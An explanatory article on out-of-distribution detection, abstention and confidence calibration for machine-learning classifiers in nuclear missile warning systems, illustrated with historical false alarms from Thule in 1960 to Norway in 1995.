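# Out-of-distribution detection and abstention as safeguards in nuclear warning systems

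## How a missile warning chain works and where a classifier fits

Out-of-distribution detection and abstention are techniques for handling inputs unlike those a machine-learning model was trained on. A detector flags such an input as unfamiliar. A model that abstains gives no label, and the case passes to another system or to a person. Both techniques come from general machine-learning research. They matter for nuclear warning because armed forces have started to use machine learning in the software that sorts satellite and radar data for signs of a missile attack. Errors in that software can be catastrophic. A false report of an attack could help cause a mistaken nuclear launch, while filtering out signs of a real attack could leave a government unable to respond before the warheads arrive.

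A missile warning system is a network of sensors, computers and people that detects missile launches, works out where the missiles are heading and informs the national leadership. The United States and Russia have run such systems since the Cold War, and China is building one. The American system is the best documented of the three, and most public knowledge of how a warning travels from sensor to president comes from it.

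### From the satellite to the president

If a large rocket motor ignited in Asia, the first American sensor to register it would probably be a satellite of the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), which detects the heat of rocket exhaust. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study of nuclear command and control for the Federation of American Scientists, expects SBIRS to give the first indication of a ballistic missile attack. The satellite sends down measurements of bright spots, and software on the ground has to link them into a track, a record of how one source of heat moves and changes over time. Fires, sensor noise and sunlight on clouds can also produce bright spots.

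Crews from Mission Delta 4, a Space Force unit headquartered at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, work with these tracks. According to Space Operations Command, the unit operates three constellations of infrared satellites and two types of ground radar. The crews examine the tracks the software shows them and send a warning onward when one looks real.

The next sensor in the chain is radar. A missile's motor burns for only a few minutes, and after that the missile gives off far less heat for infrared sensors to detect. Radar works without heat because it bounces radio waves off the missile, but the missile must first rise above the radar's horizon. For a missile crossing the Arctic, the relevant radars include those at Clear Space Force Station in Alaska. Combat Forces Command has accepted the newest one there, the Long Range Discrimination Radar, for missile warning and says it can separate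 lethal from non-lethal objects in a crowded patch of sky.

Using two sensor types with different physics is called dual phenomenology. Hays describes it as a requirement of the US system, meant to reduce false positives and give decision-makers more confidence. The reasoning is that whatever fools an infrared sensor, such as a strange reflection, is unlikely to fool a radar at the same time and place. But radar confirmation arrives later than the infrared report, and Hays thinks SBIRS indications alone might be enough to wake the president. The United States has also closed its southward-facing warning radars in Texas and Georgia, so a missile from the south might get less radar confirmation, or get it later, than one that came over the pole.

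Sensor reports then go to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe Pathfinder, a NORAD tool that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. Before Pathfinder, the data sat in separate systems and nobody at NORAD could see all of it together.

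If the warning still looks serious, a series of conference calls begins. Officers first assess the warning data. If the signs of a launch grow stronger, they move to a missile attack conference to confirm the details and prepare a response, and then to a last conference to oversee the transmission of any orders. The calls follow a script and link the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. The series can stop early, as it did at the assessment stage in 1979, after a NORAD training tape set off a warning. Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. A military aide stays close by with a briefcase of war plans and communications equipment, and the president proves his identity with codes from a card.

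The whole chain has to fit within the warning time, which Hays puts at as little as 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack and "only minutes" for regional, submarine-launched or hypersonic missiles. No official breakdown by step seems to be public, but the physics allows a rough one. The motor burn takes up the first few minutes. Ground processing should take seconds. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a Pentagon request for new threat-tracking software with a deadline of 24 September 2026, sets a limit of five seconds between the arrival of data and its display, and a goal of two. Radar confirmation on an intercontinental path has to wait several more minutes for the missile to come into view. The conferences and the president have the remaining time, and every minute spent on checking reduces it. For a missile from a nearby submarine, there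 may be almost no time left for them.

Time matters so much because of launch on warning, a posture that allows a country to retaliate after it detects an attack but before the warheads land. The United States deliberately leaves its policy vague. Hays reports that its plans contain elements of retaliation on warning, after the first detonations, and after the whole attack is over. A president prepared to wait for the first detonation would have much less to fear from a false report than one who would retaliate on warning and so depend on the chain being right.

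### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Between the raw measurements and the operator's screen, software has to separate tracks that may be missiles from tracks that are not. A classifier is a program that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. Here the input is an infrared track, and in the simplest case the labels are "real" and "false".

A typical classifier first turns the features of the track, such as speed and altitude, into a score, a number that is higher the more the track resembles past missiles. It then compares the score with a threshold that the designers choose in advance. It labels the track "real" if the score is above the threshold and "false" if it is below.

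The older way to build such a program is to write the rules by hand. Mishra and Reiner state that missile early-warning systems rely on rule-based AI to identify a launch and its trajectory, and that human operators then validate the result. In a machine-learning classifier, the rules come from examples instead. Developers give the program thousands of old tracks labeled with the right answer, and an algorithm adjusts the scoring until the scores separate the two groups as well as possible. The training distribution is the range of those examples and how often each kind appears. If the archive holds many launches of one Russian missile and two of a new Chinese one, the scoring will mostly reflect the Russian missile.

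If the classifier labels a false track "real", it may contribute to a false alarm, a report of an attack when there is none. It may also contribute to a missed attack by labelling a real missile "false". A missed attack is a real attack that people or software dismiss, filter out or report too late. Raising the classifier's threshold removes more false tracks but makes it more likely that a missile with an unusual track will score below it. If the scores of missiles and non-missiles overlap, no threshold eliminates both errors.

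The number of false labels a given threshold produces depends heavily on the base rate, the share of examined events that are real launches. Sodders's *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, an announcement by the Space Force's acquisition arm, Space Systems Command, reports more than 6,500 potential missile events each month and some 1,200 false ones for every real one. These figures imply a base rate of about 1 in 1,200, or roughly five real events a month (6,500 / 1,201 ≈ 5.4).

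The announcement calls the other 6,495 "false alarms", but nearly all of them must be tracks that an operator dismisses at a desk without anyone reporting an attack, so "false track" is a clearer term. The five real events must be things like test launches and missiles fired in regional wars, because nobody has ever attacked the United States with nuclear missiles. The log therefore gives a base rate for launches but not for a nuclear attack on the United States. Five a month is also only an average. Real launches can arrive in a burst, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Even Better’* shows in its account of the American crews on duty during Iran's missile barrage of 1 October 2024.

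Even so, the figures show why a classifier that sounds excellent can be a poor judge of a single track. Call the base rate *b*, the share of real events that the classifier labels "real" *t*, and the share of false tracks that it wrongly labels "real" *f*. Then the share of "real" labels that are correct is

*tb* / (*tb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

A hypothetical classifier that is right 99% of the time on both groups has a *t* of 0.99 and an *f* of 0.01. If *b* is 1 in 1,201, then in an average month it labels about five real events correctly but also labels 65 false tracks "real", so fewer than 8% of its "real" labels are correct. For at least half of them to be correct, it could mislabel no more than about one false track in 1,200. This is one reason a warning system needs a second sensor and a human assessment after the software has run.

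### The False Track Reduction project

The same announcement describes an attempt to use machine learning on this problem. The project, False Track Reduction using Machine Learning, won the first "Fight Tonight" contest, in which Space Systems Command staff compete for money to carry out their own ideas. It received $3 million towards a total budget of $5.4 million. Kane compares the idea to "spam filters for false missile events" in *Three innovative ideas win fast-track funding in SSC’s inaugural Fight Tonight Competition*.

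The algorithms use dozens of features of a track, including its motion, speed and altitude, to classify it as real or false while the event is still going on. In a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the method cut the number of false tracks by 80% and discarded no real event. Neither announcement gives the number of real tracks, which is needed to judge how strong that second result is. Northrop Grumman, the contractor that built the software, reports a 70% reduction for what may be the same method, using archived real and false tracks from SBIRS. Its *Ground Systems* page, which gives this figure, does not explain the difference.

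Applied to the published monthly figures, the two claims work out as follows.

| | False tracks a month | False tracks per real event | False tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | about 6,500 | 1,200 | about 217 |
| 70% reduction | about 1,950 | 360 | about 65 |
| 80% reduction | about 1,300 | 240 | about 43 |

The calculation may be too generous in assuming that the filter covers every source of tracks. Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, describes the filter as software for the SBIRS satellites in geosynchronous orbit, where each satellite stays over roughly the same part of the Earth. Either way, the filter would save operators a great deal of work but still leave hundreds of false tracks for every real one, so its "real" label would mean little more than that a person should check the track.

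It is less clear what happens to a track that the software scores as false. The Space Force wants fewer false events to reach its operators, which implies that the software removes some of them from view. But John Stengel, who directs the relevant business at Northrop Grumman, told the defence news site C4ISRNET that the system will still present a track to the operator for a decision when it does not look like a real missile. Both can be true if the software removes the tracks that are most clearly false and passes on the doubtful ones. The public descriptions do not specify how it separates the two, or whether an operator can call up a track that has been removed. This matters because an operator cannot question a track that never appears on the screen.

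The Space Force planned to accept Northrop's False Track Reduction software for operations by the second quarter of fiscal year 2025, which ended in March 2025, but no public source confirms that it did. Space Systems Command announced the acceptance of mobile SBIRS ground stations in April 2025. In September, the Space Force announced the acceptance of FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution), the new ground software for the infrared satellites. The official announcements do not mention False Track Reduction. *Space Systems Command Funds Five Fight Tonight Solutions to Pressing USSF Challenges* (Sodders, 2026) covers the contest's fourth round but does not discuss its first winner. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), an overview for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes the software only as something Northrop was developing in 2024.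 The Space Force may have accepted the filter without announcing it, absorbed it into another programme or dropped it.

### What is public and what is secret

Machine learning has probably entered American missile warning through FORGE. The 11th Space Warning Squadron, part of Mission Delta 4, accepted the new processing software on 23 September 2025. Space Systems Command credits it with better sensor processing, longer tracking and faster detection, and does not mention machine learning. However, a press release from the developer, SciTec (2025), advertises "AI/ML throughout the stack" and claims that the software greatly increases the system's sensitivity, so that it can detect more and stealthier threats sooner. SciTec does not explain which steps use machine learning or how often they err. Stengel told C4ISRNET that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks, so if SciTec's sensitivity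 claim is right, the software also adds to the sorting problem that classifiers are supposed to relieve.

The Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for AI that fuses radar, satellite imagery, live video and intelligence reports, and that attaches a confidence score to each alert. The alerts should work whether an analyst takes part in each decision, a human supervises and can step in, or the workflow is fully automated. The unit also acknowledges that existing tools struggle to follow emerging threats and to keep their threat models current. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) links the request to missile and drone wars such as those in Ukraine and Iran, and includes nothing specific to nuclear attack. But strategic and regional warning share satellites and crews, so a tool bought for one could well be used for the other.

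Saalman's 2026 survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, lists radars and early-warning platforms among the places where China has integrated AI for decision-making and situational awareness. A Chinese government white paper from November 2025 names strategic early warning as a capability the country is building. Official sources give few concrete details beyond that, and most of what outsiders know comes from technical journals, the media and industry. Chinese academics have discussed the subject more openly. Saalman cites one at Dalian Maritime University who argued in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and so reduce the danger of misjudgement.

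Even less information is public about Russia. It operates its own infrared satellites and a ring of large ground radars. There seems to be no official public account of a machine-learning classifier in its warning chain, but that is not evidence that none exists.

Even for American systems, outsiders lack the information to judge a classifier, because the thresholds, training data and operational error rates are not public. SBIRS went through formal certification to show that it performs as intended under extreme conditions, but Hays notes that the rules for such certification are secret. He also doubts that the existing certification approach will carry over easily from closed systems, which engineers can test from end to end, to networks of many cheaper satellites that use AI in processing.

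### Filtering, assessment and the decision to launch

None of these programs launches anything. American policy is to always keep a human "in the loop" for any step critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, as General Anthony Cotton, then the head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025. Mishra and Reiner write that most nuclear-armed states have policies requiring human judgement in nuclear weapons decisions. In 2024, China and the United States jointly affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, though Saalman observes that China's 2025 white paper returned to a broader phrase, "relevant weapon systems".

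Filtering, assessment and the decision to launch are separate activities. Filtering determines which tracks a person examines. In assessment, crews and then commanders judge whether a track is part of an attack. The president decides whether to launch. Promises of human control are firmest for the launch decision, while machine learning is being introduced in filtering. Cotton's wording does cover actions that inform the president, which arguably include filtering. The policy leaves open whether a human is "in the loop" when software removes a track before anyone looks at it.

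The filter's position also makes its false alarms easier to correct than its misses. If it passes a false track, an operator, a conference of commanders and usually a radar still check that track before it can influence a president. If it removes a real missile's track, the infrared report is lost, and unless another satellite detects the missile, radar has to find it without that help several minutes later. That might be tolerable in an attack with 25 minutes of warning, but it might not be in one with ten.

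Such a filter learns from an archive of past events. Stengel told C4ISRNET that when countries modify their weapons or bring out new ones, developers have to add these to the training scenarios. Until they do, the classifier has no examples of the new weapon, and the first launch that matters could come during that time. It also has no examples of harmless events that no satellite has recorded before. An ordinary classifier still scores these unfamiliar events, compares each score with a threshold, and labels them like any others. A low score may mean that the track closely resembles thousands of old false tracks or that it resembles nothing in the archive, and the label does not distinguish the two.

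## Unfamiliar, ambiguous and wrong: three conditions tested on past false alarms

An unfamiliar input, ambiguous evidence and a wrong label are separate conditions, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about the other two. A track that resembles nothing in the archive can still be easy to judge. The evidence can be too ambiguous to judge even when the track resembles thousands of old ones, and a label can be wrong when nothing about the track looks odd.

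### Telling the conditions apart

Here *x* stands for the features of a track and *y* for what the track really is, "real" or "false". The training distribution gives every set of features a probability density, *p*(*x*), which is high where the archive has many similar tracks and low where it has few or none. An input is unfamiliar if *p*(*x*) is low. The evidence is ambiguous if tracks with the same features are sometimes real and sometimes false, so that the probability *P*(*y* = real | *x*) is well away from 0 and 1. The label is wrong if it differs from *y*.

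Some invented examples show how each condition can occur alone. Suppose the archive holds launches from land and submarines, but none from a barge in the South Pacific. A large rocket then lifts off from such a barge, burns brightly for three minutes and accelerates steadily. The input is unfamiliar because no earlier track began there. But it is unambiguous, since only a rocket behaves like this, and the classifier correctly labels the track "real".

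Suppose the archive contains 1,000 short, faint tracks that satellites recorded through cloud. Small rockets caused 500 of them and gas flares caused the other 500. A new track with the same features is familiar, but the evidence is ambiguous, so the classifier can only guess. If it guesses "real" and the track was a rocket, the label is right by luck. Another thousand such examples would not improve the guess, but radar might show whether the track was a rocket.

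A label can be wrong even when the track is neither unfamiliar nor ambiguous. Suppose developers mistakenly entered 300 test flights of a small missile in the archive as "false". The next flight looks just like the others, so it is familiar, and the evidence is unambiguous because every track of this type is in fact a missile. The classifier still labels it "false", probably with a score far below the threshold.

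A detector would flag only the barge launch, which the classifier labelled correctly. It would pass the other two tracks, including the one with the wrong label.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a source other than the training distribution, which is slightly different from being unfamiliar. A detector has direct access only to an input's features, not its source. A rare example from the training distribution can look unusual, and an input from another source can look ordinary, a possibility that mattered in the 1979 false alarm.

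### Kinds and degrees of novelty

One way new data can differ from old data is what machine-learning researchers call covariate shift, in which known kinds of object appear under new conditions. The distribution of the features, *p*(*x*), changes, while the relation between features and truth, *P*(*y* | *x*), stays the same. An example would be a familiar Russian missile seen through volcanic ash or from the angle of a new satellite. A correct label still exists, and a good classifier may well give it, so flagging the input as unfamiliar can be a nuisance.

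In semantic shift, the object is of a kind the classifier was not trained on. If a classifier's only labels are missile, forest fire and gas flare, it obviously has no correct label for a meteor. A warning filter with only the labels "real" and "false" hides this problem, because a meteor fits under "false" and a new type of missile fits under "real".

Novelty also comes in degrees. Near OOD inputs, such as a new missile that burns ten seconds longer than an old one, share most of their features with the training examples. Far OOD inputs, such as a garbled message that gives a missile a negative speed, differ from them in many ways or by a wide margin. No fixed boundary separates the two, and the distance depends on what the detector measures. A detector that receives only positions, for example, can't distinguish two objects by their speeds.

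This section tests these definitions on the best-known false alarms. None of the warning systems involved is known to have used a machine-learning classifier, let alone an OOD detector, so judgements about what a detector would have done are counterfactual. They assume a detector at the stage where the problem arose, trained on the data available there before the alarm. That stage might be a sensor, a central computer or the messages between command posts.

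### The moon over Thule, 1960

The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) was a group of very large radars built to detect Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. Its first site, at Thule in Greenland, began initial operations at the start of October 1960. On 5 October the moon rose in front of it. According to Ray's official Air Force history, *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, the moonrise triggered alarm level five at NORAD, then the highest level.

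The radar detected echoes from a real object, but their apparent distance was misleading. A radar calculates distance from the time a pulse takes to return as an echo. Engineers had designed BMEWS for a range of 4,800 km, from which an echo returns in about 0.03 seconds. The moon's echo took 2.6 seconds, by which time the radar had sent many more pulses. An echo from an old pulse can then be mistaken for a quick echo of a recent one, and Time's *Reaching for the Moon* reports that the moon appeared on the screens just as missiles at much closer range might have.

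The Air Force's 1957 requirement, as Ray summarises it, was for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena. The moon was not on the list, and *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) describes it as a problem nobody had considered during the design. The paper also reports that the warning came with a stated certainty of 99.9%, though the official histories do not give that figure. If it is right, the system reported near certainty in a warning triggered by an object its designers had not considered.

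People resolved the alarm by noticing that no predicted point of impact had appeared, as it should have for a missile track. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a study for the Department of Defense, agree with Ray and add that both NORAD and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, treated the alarm as false. Stone and Banner, in *Radars for the Detection and Tracking of Ballistic Missiles, Satellites, and Planets*, credit an Air Force captain at Thule who briefly turned off the transmitter in the affected sector, saw the echoes stop and inferred that they came from the moon. They date the event to 6 September, a month earlier than the other accounts, so their version needs some caution.

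This was semantic shift, as defined above, because the moon was a new kind of object for the system. Whether it was near or far depends on the feature, since the moon's apparent distance was close to a missile's but its motion was nothing like one's. Ray records that 20 minutes passed between the first report from the lower of the radar's two beams and the first from the upper one, whereas planners expected a Soviet missile's entire flight to last 33 to 46 minutes. McManus (1996), a technician who worked at Thule, says in the memoir *BMEWS* that the angles, speeds and Doppler data (the changes in frequency that reveal an object's speed) did not fit a real threat, but that the number of returns swamped the computer.

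A detector that received the Doppler data and the timing would therefore probably have flagged the moon. But the site was only days old and would have recorded very few ordinary echoes, so the detector might also have flagged almost everything else, including a real Soviet missile, which would have been just as unfamiliar.

The permanent remedy dealt only with the moon. RCA, the main contractor, proposed a test that would have removed most of the moon echoes. A team from Lincoln Laboratory then found that changing the radar's frequency about every two seconds would remove them all, because the radar would be on another frequency by the time the echo came back. Soon afterwards, vehicles near the antennas and signal generators used in maintenance caused false reports. Once technicians had dealt with those, satellites and their fragments began to set off alarms at both Thule and the second site,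 in Alaska. Each remedy removed only one source of trouble, which is perhaps the best historical argument for a detector that responds to unfamiliarity in general, without a list of things to look for.

### Exercise data and a faulty chip, 1979 and 1980

Nothing unusual reached the sensors in the two most famous American alarms. The false information arose in the computers and communications equipment behind them.

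On 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD, SAC, the Pentagon's command center and its alternate site showed a full-scale Soviet missile attack. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, software that simulated a Soviet attack was running as a test of NORAD's computers, and its output somehow passed into the regular warning display. The collection calls the common explanation, that someone loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, also attributes the alarm to test data that had entered the live computers.

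The picture on the screens was familiar and unambiguous. Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that American officers had practised responding to just this kind of attack. The lack of any matching report from the sensors showed that the alarm was false. Radar sites reported no attack to the warning center, and the Union of Concerned Scientists says that the alarm ended after six minutes, when satellite data failed to confirm it.

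The exercise data were OOD in the strict sense, because they came from a simulator and the system was supposed to display real events. Whether a detector would have flagged them as unfamiliar depends on its training data. A detector trained only on real sensor reports, none of which had ever contained a mass attack, would almost certainly have flagged them. But developers who want a system to recognise a mass nuclear attack have to train it on simulations, because there are no real examples. A detector trained that way would probably have classified the exercise data as familiar, perhaps with a higher familiarity score than a real attack would have received.

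It would have been better to check whether the system's stages agreed. The display showed hundreds of missiles while the sensor feeds showed none, and a detector that received both could have flagged the mismatch. An ordinary program could have done the same with one hand-written rule requiring a sensor report for every missile on the display. A secure marker on all test data might also have worked, provided that the unexplained failure did not remove it.

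The June 1980 alarms began further down the chain, in the messages NORAD constantly sent to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These filler messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a Senate investigation, reports that a faulty integrated circuit randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s, in different spaces and in messages to different command posts.

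At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but SAC's duty controller still ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later the Pentagon's command center received indications of submarine-launched missiles too. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off before the alert ended. The fault had appeared in a smaller form on 28 May, and it returned on 6 June while NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration to find the cause.

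According to the military talking paper *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), in all three events large missile counts such as 200 and 2,000 appeared suddenly, and different centers received different indications at different times. Hart and Goldwater found that the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a missile launch would produce, and the command posts disagreed with one another.

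A detector trained on the outgoing messages would have flagged these, but its flags would have been almost useless because it would also have flagged the correct number in a real attack. Normal messages contained zeros, so any other number would have been unfamiliar. The sequence of numbers was the useful evidence, because the number of missiles that an enemy has launched can rise but cannot return to zero a few seconds later. The command posts should also have received the same number. A simple consistency check could have tested both conditions without machine learning, and NORAD added error checks to its messages afterwards. Before the alarms, its staff had no display of what the system was sending to the other command posts, so they could not see even an obvious error at this stage.

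An erratic count is good evidence that the count is wrong, but it does not show whether missiles are in the air. This limit of consistency checks worried Hart and Goldwater, who asked whether the crews could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had come first.

Sources disagree about which false alarm produced the missile counts in a well-known story. A military assistant is said to have woken Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at 3 a.m. to report some 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. The National Security Archive, relying on Robert Gates's memoir, places the calls in November 1979. Kimball (2019) and Wright's *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* (2016) place them in June 1980. A fault that turns zeros into 2s could produce 2,200 but not 250, although figures recalled years later are weak evidence. If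 the calls came in 1979, that alarm may also have contained a jump large enough for a check to flag. But both simulated and real attacks could grow that fast by design.

### Sunlight and a research rocket, 1983 and 1995

The two Russian cases are much less well documented. Neither had a public investigation comparable to the Senate's, and much of the detail comes from participants who spoke years later.

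In September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) calls this a system malfunction and says that only a doubting overnight officer prevented a retaliatory launch. That probably overstates the role of the officer, Stanislav Petrov, who assessed the satellite data and reported to his superiors but had no authority to launch anything. He did, however, report the alarm as false even though the computer rated it as highly reliable.

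The usual explanation for the false alarm is reflected sunlight. The Soviet satellites observed American missile fields at a shallow angle, so that the exhaust of a rising missile would stand out against the blackness of space. On that night the sun, the satellite and high clouds over the United States apparently lined up so that reflected light reached the sensor and looked like exhaust. If so, this was covariate shift, because clouds and sunlight were known sources of infrared light but appeared in a new geometry.

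The reflection was also a near-OOD input, because it resembled a launch in the feature the satellite was designed to detect. Hart and Goldwater describe the same difficulty in the American satellites of the time, which compared each infrared signature with those of earlier Soviet missiles.

A detector might have flagged the reflections if it had received the positions of the sun and the satellite and had learned how rare that alignment was. A detector that received only the brightness and its changes over time could easily have classified the reflections as an ordinary launch. The published accounts do not contain enough data to choose between these possibilities.

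Petrov relied on a different kind of unfamiliarity: the alarm did not match the attack he had been taught to expect. He had learned that an American first strike would involve a huge number of missiles, so five made little sense to him, and ground radar did not confirm them. The same comparison would have misled an American officer in November 1979, when the false attack closely matched the expected one. It would also mislead an officer facing a real attack that began with five missiles.

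On 25 January 1995, Russian radar detected a rocket rising off the coast of Norway. It was a Black Brant XII, which Norwegian and American scientists had launched from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Its early flight resembled that of a missile from an American submarine in the Norwegian Sea. Some Russian officers apparently feared a single nuclear explosion at high altitude, meant to blind their radars before a larger attack. Norway had told the Russian government about the launch in advance, but the notice did not reach the radar crew. By most accounts the alert went as far as President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase, although experts disagree about how serious the danger was. Several minutes of tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

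Here the radar was right, and so was any software that reported a large rocket in flight. A classifier with the labels used for American infrared tracks would have correctly labelled this one "real". People could have erred at the next stage, when they had to decide whether the rocket was part of an attack. The evidence was ambiguous for the first few minutes because either a harmless rocket or a hostile missile could have followed the observed path.

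The rocket was unfamiliar too. It was larger than earlier research rockets from Andøya and flew much higher, so a detector that monitored the radar tracks could well have flagged it. If the archive had no research rockets of this type, this was semantic shift, and a near case of it, because a research rocket and a missile are similar machines. But the flag would have added little, because the crew already knew that something unusual was in the air. They needed to know whose it was, which they would have learned from the missing notice, and where it was going, which they learned from more tracking.

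American radar crews had faced a similar ambiguity on 15 March 1980, when the Soviet Union fired four submarine-launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. GAO reports that one missile appeared to be on course to hit the United States. The missiles were real, the sensor was working, and Soviet exercises were familiar, so an out-of-distribution detector might not have flagged the launch. But the evidence about the missile's target was ambiguous enough for NORAD to call in senior officers.

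### What a detector might have flagged

The counterfactual judgements in the last column of the table are based on published descriptions of these alarms, since nobody has run a detector on the original data.

| Case | What the sensors or computers showed | What was unfamiliar, and at which stage | How people resolved it | Could a detector at that stage have flagged it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, 1960 | Radar echoes at the highest alarm level | The moon, a new kind of object, at the radar | No impact predictions followed | Probably, if it received speed and timing as well as distance |
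| NORAD, November 1979 | A full-scale Soviet attack | The source of the data, in the central computers; the content matched exercises | Satellites and radars showed no attack | Probably not, if it had learned from simulated attacks; a comparison with the sensors could have caught it |
| NORAD, June 1980 | Missile counts that jumped, cleared and differed between centers | Corrupted numbers, in outgoing messages | Sensors showed nothing and the numbers made no sense | Almost certainly, but a simple consistency check would have been more useful |
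| Soviet Union, 1983 | Five missile launches | Sunlight on clouds in a rare alignment, at the satellite | Petrov doubted so small an attack, and radar did not confirm it | Uncertain; it would have needed data on the sun's position |
| Russia, 1995 | A large rocket rising near Norway | A new research rocket, at the radar | Further tracking showed that it was not heading for Russia | Quite possibly, but a flag would not have shown whether it was hostile |

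The share of favourable answers should not be treated as a detection rate, because five publicised cases are not a random sample of false alarms. They are famous because they went far up the chain of command, someone investigated them, or a participant talked. The public did not know about the alarm of 28 May 1980 until the National Security Archive published documents about it in 2012.

The Senate investigation gives some idea of how many events the famous cases leave out. Between January 1979 and June 1980, the American command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings or changes to the sensors, and another 147 to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. Hart and Goldwater counted only four events in those 18 months that led to the next level, a threat assessment conference. Two were the computer alarms of November 1979 and June 1980. The other two,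 which few people remember, were the Soviet exercise near the Kuril Islands and an old rocket body falling out of orbit, which a radar mistook for a submarine-launched missile in October 1979.

Computer and communications faults were far rarer than doubtful sensor readings. NORAD spokesmen put them at two or three a year, although nobody had kept records of them before June 1980. But they account for two of the three American cases in the table, so the famous alarms seem to over-represent faults that a consistency check could catch and under-represent the doubtful sensor readings for which an OOD detector would be more useful. GAO considered the computer failures preventable but expected radar to keep producing false launch reports, because no system could cover every exception.

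The list is also one-sided because it includes only alarms that people recognised as false in time. An alarm they failed to recognise might have led to a nuclear war that nobody survived to record. Since all five alarms were false, they provide no evidence on how a detector would treat a real attack.

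## What a model's stated confidence measures

The warning at Thule reportedly came with a certainty of 99.9%, and in 1983 the Soviet computer rated its false alarm as highly reliable. Operators will probably see more such ratings, since the Defense Innovation Unit has asked for a confidence score on every alert. In a neural network, a common kind of machine-learning classifier, the score usually comes from a short final formula that compares the known labels with one another. How well the score estimates the chance that the label is right depends on how developers have checked it and on whether the inputs still resemble the ones used in that check.

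### From scores to probabilities

A neural network passes the features of an input through layers of simple arithmetic and ends with one score for each label. The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. If label *k* has the score *z*ₖ, its probability is

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the labels. The model's confidence is normally the largest of these probabilities.

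Softmax converts a classifier's scores into probabilities that add up to one across its labels for every input, which leaves no probability for "none of these". Suppose the labels are missile, forest fire and gas flare. A clear view of a missile produces the scores 11, 7 and 7, and a meteor produces 1, −3 and −3. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, which are the same in both cases, so the classifier reports "missile" with 96.5% confidence both times. The meteor's much lower scores might suggest that no label fits it well, but the reported confidence doesn't reflect them.

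Developers can add such a label, but it needs training examples, and nobody can collect examples of everything that isn't a missile, a fire or a flare. Some designs partly avoid this problem. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that an extra class of a particular form stops confidence in the original labels from growing without limit far from the training data. That would help with a garbled message, but it would help little with a new missile that burns ten seconds longer than an old one.

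### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the inputs it labels with 90% confidence, it should label 90% correctly, and the same should hold at every other confidence level.

The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort labelled test cases into bins by confidence, and in each bin they compare the average confidence with the share of correct labels. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more cases:

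ECE = Σ_b (*n*_b / *N*) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where *n*_b is the number of cases in bin *b* and *N* is the total. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 test tracks have an average confidence of 95% and 90% of their labels are right. The other 200 have an average confidence of 70%, and 60% of their labels are right. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06, or six percentage points.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that ECE depends somewhat on the choice of bins and can be unreliable for small test sets. More seriously, a useless classifier can get a perfect score. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) describe a model that ignores its input and always reports how common each label is. With one real event for every 1,200 false ones, such a model would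 label every track "false" with 99.92% confidence, so it would have an ECE of zero and miss every missile. A low ECE for a warning filter therefore means very little unless it is reported with the share of missiles the filter misses.

Neural networks are often overconfident after training, and temperature scaling is a simple correction. Developers divide every score by the same positive number *T*, the temperature, before applying softmax. They choose the *T* that gives the most probability to the correct labels of examples kept out of training (formally, the *T* that minimises the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability given to the correct label). A *T* above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together. A *T* of 2 lowers the 96.5% confidence in the example above to 79%.

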